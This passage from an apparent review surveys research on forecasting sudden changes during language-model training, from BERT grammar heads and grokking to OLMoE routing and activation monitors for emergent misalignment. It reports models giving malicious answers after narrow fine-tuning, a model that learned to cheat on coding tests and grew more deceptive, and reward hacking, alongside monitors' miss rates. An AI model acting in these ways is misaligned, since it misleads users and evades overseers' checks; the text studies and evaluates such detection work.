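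### Attention to grammar

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Earlier work had found that trained BERT models contain attention heads that each specialise in a grammatical relation, such as the link between a verb and its object or between a noun and an adjective describing it. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. They measured it by using the attention to predict how the words of a sentence depend on each other, and counting how many of the predicted links were right. To measure grammatical ability, they gave the model pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not, and checked how often it rated the acceptable one higher. Random guessing would score 50%.

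In each of three runs, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attention structure appeared abruptly at the start of this drop, and the grammar score began to rise sharply later in the drop, less than about 10,000 steps after the structure appeared.

Anyone with a set of parsed sentences could compute this signal during a first run, but it would be hard to use as a warning. Chen and colleagues date each change to the point where its curve bends upwards most sharply, which they find by comparing the steps before and after it. If the comparison covers 5,000 steps on each side, as in their example, confirming the bend takes at least half of the lead time. The changes also came at similar times in every run, so a forecaster who had seen one run could have guessed the timing of the next without measuring anything inside the model. Across random seeds, the strength of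 the structure was uncorrelated with how capable the model became.

The stronger evidence comes from an intervention. Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically connected words. After 100,000 steps, the models compared as follows:

| Attention structure | Loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
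| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing the structure throughout training also removed the sudden rise in the grammar score, which is good evidence that the ability depends on the structure rather than merely following it. But the suppressed models still scored 67%, well above guessing, so they learned some grammar in another way. The penalty may also have hurt them simply by making it harder to use closely related words. Encouraging the structure didn't improve the grammar score at all, so a stronger signal doesn't necessarily mean a stronger ability.

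The timing of the suppression mattered too. Suppressed models improved early, at around step 6,000, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a competing strategy. If they lifted the penalty well before then, the attention structure appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. If they lifted it long afterwards, the structure never appeared abruptly. Lifting it during the early improvement produced the worst models. A warning could therefore be useful even if it came only shortly before a sudden improvement, because developers would know when not to change the training settings.

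Barez and colleagues describe a similar order of events when models learn facts. Attention circuits for recall formed during a plateau in performance, which then improved rapidly. They count both cases as evidence that internal changes can come before improvements in performance, but not as forecasts.

### Two-step reasoning

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, used knowledge of a circuit to explain which questions a network would get wrong. They trained eight-layer transformers on invented facts and on conclusions that combine two of them. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together give the year Barack's wife was born. The facts covered 2,000 entities, with 20 facts each. The networks saw 5% of these facts on their own but never as part of a conclusion.

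In one run, the training data contained 7.2 conclusions for every fact. The network had fitted this data by about step 14,000, but until then it got at most 9% of unseen conclusions right. Its accuracy on them approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps. Its accuracy on conclusions built from the set-aside facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced one internal state at a time with the corresponding state from a slightly different question, and checked whether the answer changed. The lower layers look up the first fact and store the result, "Michelle", in layer 5. The upper layers then use "Michelle" and the second relation to look up the year. When the plateau began, "Michelle" was already present in layer 5 but had very little effect on the answer. Its effect grew during grokking, so at the start of the plateau the network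 still had to build the second step.

This layout explains the failure on the set-aside facts. The upper layers need their own copy of any fact used in the second step, and nothing in training makes them store a fact that never appears there. A researcher who knew the circuit could predict which questions a network would get wrong, even though its accuracy on ordinary test questions was nearly perfect. Wang and colleagues explained the failure only after seeing it, so they haven't demonstrated such a prediction. In a second task, comparing two entities, the networks did handle set-aside facts, and Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the circuit's layout.

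The circuit is less informative about timing. Researchers can track its growth using only training examples, but Wang and colleagues identified the important connections after grokking and didn't propose a threshold that would predict it in advance.

Their results also limit where the idea of a critical dataset size applies. Networks generalised faster when there were more conclusions per fact, but adding more facts at the same ratio made no difference to the relative delay. Counting what each circuit must store shows why. With F facts and r conclusions per fact, memorising requires storing F(1 + r) items, while the two-step circuit stores each fact at most twice, or 2F items. The ratio between them is at least

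(1 + r) / 2

and doesn't depend on F. It is 4.1 when r is 7.2, and 9.5 when r is 18, at which point the network got nearly 97% of unseen conclusions right before it had finished fitting the training data. Here, unlike in modular addition, the cost of the rule grows with the number of facts.

### Expert routes during pretraining

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model of practical size. In each layer of this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends every token to a few of many small networks, called experts. Li and colleagues recorded which experts the model used for each text and calculated two measures from these routes.

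The first measure compares the routes that different texts take through the experts. A text's route lists, for each layer, the experts it relies on most heavily, in descending order, until they cover 70% of the total weight. The distance between two routes is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. If one text uses experts 3, 1 and 5 in some layer and another uses 3, 2 and 5, that layer adds one substitution.

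The second measure compares neighbouring layers for a single text. The router has a list of numbers for each expert, which it uses to decide how well a token suits that expert. Li and colleagues average these lists according to how much the text uses each expert, then check whether the averages in consecutive layers point in similar directions. They call this consistency. (Their printed formula subtracts the similarity from 1, so that a high value would mean an inconsistent route, but their reported correlations treat a high value as consistent.)

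Early in training, nearly all texts took the same route. The routes diverged as the model memorised texts, and then the routes of related texts became more alike again. A short distance between routes can therefore mean either that the model has started to generalise or that it has barely been trained.

Li and colleagues compared both measures with benchmark accuracy in mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. The correlations were between −0.93 and −0.98 for distance and between 0.92 and 0.99 for consistency. Validation loss correlated much more weakly with accuracy, between −0.58 and 0.55. Both route measures need only training texts, so developers could use them without fine-tuning and testing every checkpoint.

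But these correlations were calculated from very few checkpoints. Li and colleagues had ten from a single training run, and included only those after accuracy began its sustained rise. They report rank correlations of 0.949 for mathematics, 0.975 for common sense and 0.986 for code, which are the values that four, five and six checkpoints would give if the two rankings agreed perfectly apart from one tie. With so few checkpoints, almost anything that changes steadily would correlate strongly with rising accuracy, including the number of training steps, which they didn't use as a baseline.

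The measures also track generalisation instead of forecasting it. Choosing the checkpoints required knowing when accuracy had started to rise. Choosing the texts required the finished model, because a text counted as memorised only if its loss stayed close to its final value. Nobody has fixed a threshold for either measure and tested it on another training run.

Whether this is grokking is also debatable. OLMoE saw most of its training text about once, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that its loss can be low even on texts it hasn't reached yet. They also grouped the benchmark questions by the checkpoint from which the model answered them reliably, so each group's accuracy was bound to jump at its own checkpoint.

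### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model on a small dataset, can change the model's behaviour within a few dozen steps. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of this misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Of the 2.1 million features, the one that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly responds to the speech of morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening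 it made misaligned models behave better.

They then fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples each, varying the share that were bad. The toxic persona became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

The feature rose at a smaller share of bad data than the misbehaviour did, which looks like an early warning. However, each share was a separate model, so the experiment doesn't show that the feature rises before the misbehaviour within a training run. If the model trained on 5% bad data really is harmless, flagging it would be a false alarm. But the feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main test too, but it was more deceptive on other tests, so here the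 feature reflected a real problem that the main test had missed.

Wang and colleagues point out that their case was relatively easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was and had prompts that produced it, and the fine-tuning was brief enough for the same autoencoder to work before and after it.

Researchers may be able to choose which features to watch in a new model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that the same kinds of features changed in every model it examined. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play became stronger, while features for refusal and empathetic language became weaker. But the paper compared models after fine-tuning, so it doesn't show when during fine-tuning these features change.

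### A monitor tested on new runs

The most careful test of timing comes from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. Before fine-tuning, they found seven directions in a language model's activations that correspond to traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten steps during fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activations had moved along each direction. A statistical model fitted to runs on four datasets used these seven measurements to estimate how often the language model would give misaligned answers. An estimate above 6% triggered an alarm.

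The monitor was tested on 36 runs with three new datasets and four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It missed 4 (1.8%) of the 217 checkpoints at which the model was above 6%, and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 251. A monitor using seven random directions instead missed 44% of the checkpoints above 6%, and one using the training loss missed 47%.

The monitor gave almost no advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became misaligned, four set it off before misbehaviour passed 6%. It went off at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and afterwards in the other four. The average lead was 0.4 steps. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend it as a low-compute way to decide which checkpoints to test more thoroughly.

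The monitor should be expected to give almost no advance warning, because it was fitted to the rate of misbehaviour at the same checkpoint. A perfect version would go off exactly when that rate passed 6%. All five false positives came in runs that later became misaligned, so the only early warnings were counted as errors. A monitor fitted to the rate 20 or 30 steps later might do better, but none was tested.

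The monitor raised no false alarms in the 12 runs that never became misaligned. This is encouraging, but 12 runs are too few to establish that its false-alarm rate is low.

In a harder test, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned models on either good or bad advice about extreme sports, using the same questions for both. In Llama, the good advice moved the activations 72% as far as the bad advice did, so the size of the movement alone would be a poor warning sign. Using all seven directions, the monitor missed 6% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 1% of the safe ones.

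The method didn't always transfer to new settings. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the version fitted to the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint, and refitting it to the new model reduced the miss rate to 16%. The method also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began.

Other signals may predict later failures. Barez and colleagues cite a method that predicts reward hacking later in training from quantities such as the diversity of a model's outputs and how far its behaviour has drifted. Given one case that will lead to reward hacking and one that won't, the method ranks the first higher about 82% of the time. These signals describe the training process as a whole and don't require knowledge of any circuit.

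### A sudden turn that didn't recur

Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that emergent misalignment comes with a sharp change inside the model. They fine-tuned only a small add-on, an adapter, and left the original weights unchanged. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, training it on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again.

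To detect a sharp turn, Rao and colleagues compared the adapter's position at each step with its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. Their score is −1 if the adapter moves in a straight line and +1 if it completely reverses direction. The score spiked at around step 200 in the first round but not in the second, even though the model quickly stopped misbehaving in the second. They conclude that sharp turns don't consistently accompany misalignment. Even a reliable spike would be visible only five steps late, because the score uses later positions.

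They also found a flaw in their measure of recovery, because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. With the original data, the model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and then resisted becoming misaligned again. Once the lengths matched, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. An internal signal calibrated on the original data might therefore have responded partly to answer length. Most of these results come from one model and one dataset, so they cast doubt on this particular signal more than on internal signals in general.

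For fine-tuning, ordinary tests may be enough. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on insecure code for 40 steps and testing them for misalignment every five steps. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before any misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of task performance. An internal monitor that gives no earlier warning is worth using only if it takes fewer resources than such tests. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor avoids generating and grading answers at every checkpoint, but it needs graded runs for calibration.

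### Are the jumps real?

Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many sudden gains in language models come from scoring methods that make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points, and the tokens are independent, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and then 34.9%.

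Where this happens, researchers can predict the jump from the model's chance of getting each token right, without looking inside the model. Barez and colleagues accept that this effect explains some reported jumps but not all, since others also appear in continuous scores and in the loss on individual examples. It does not explain the changes in BERT, which Chen and colleagues also found with continuous measures.

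The objection is more serious for emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues count an answer as misaligned only if an AI judge scores its alignment below 30 out of 100. The average score could fall a long way before many answers drop below 30. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also used a threshold, so a more graded score might have changed at 5% bad data too, and the toxic persona would then have given no earlier warning than ordinary testing. They don't report that comparison. The same doubt applies to the late jumps in OLMoE, where each benchmark answer is marked either right or wrong.

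Forecasting can still be useful even if the underlying improvement is smooth, because people may care about the abrupt score. For example, a program that fails because of one wrong token is useless. But the objection means that an internal signal should have to predict the change better than a smooth measure of behaviour does, not just better than a score that stays at zero.

Forecasts based only on behaviour can also work. Barez and colleagues describe a method that fine-tunes small models on a task, which makes the ability to do it appear in weaker models than usual. The method measures how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data and extrapolates to models without fine-tuning. It can predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation will have the ability.

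### Does it matter if grokking is rare?

Jeffares and van der Schaar object that grokking hardly occurs outside contrived settings. Researchers have produced it with other kinds of data, such as images, but they did so by making the starting weights far larger than usual. The evidence from OLMoE doesn't settle whether they are right, because of how Li and colleagues selected their examples. The two-step reasoning networks did grok, but on invented facts repeated many times during training.

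If grokking is rare, we have little reason to expect the laws describing its delay to apply to language models, which are trained on most of their text only once. This doesn't affect the evidence from BERT or fine-tuning, because neither involves grokking.

Jeffares and van der Schaar think grokking is still worth studying as an extreme case for testing general theories. They say it has shown that a sudden jump can hide steady progress, which better measures would reveal. They also recommend preregistration, in which researchers commit to their hypotheses and methods before seeing the results. Nghiem and colleagues came close to this by setting their directions and threshold before testing on new datasets, whereas the studies of BERT, two-step reasoning and OLMoE all analysed training runs after they had finished.
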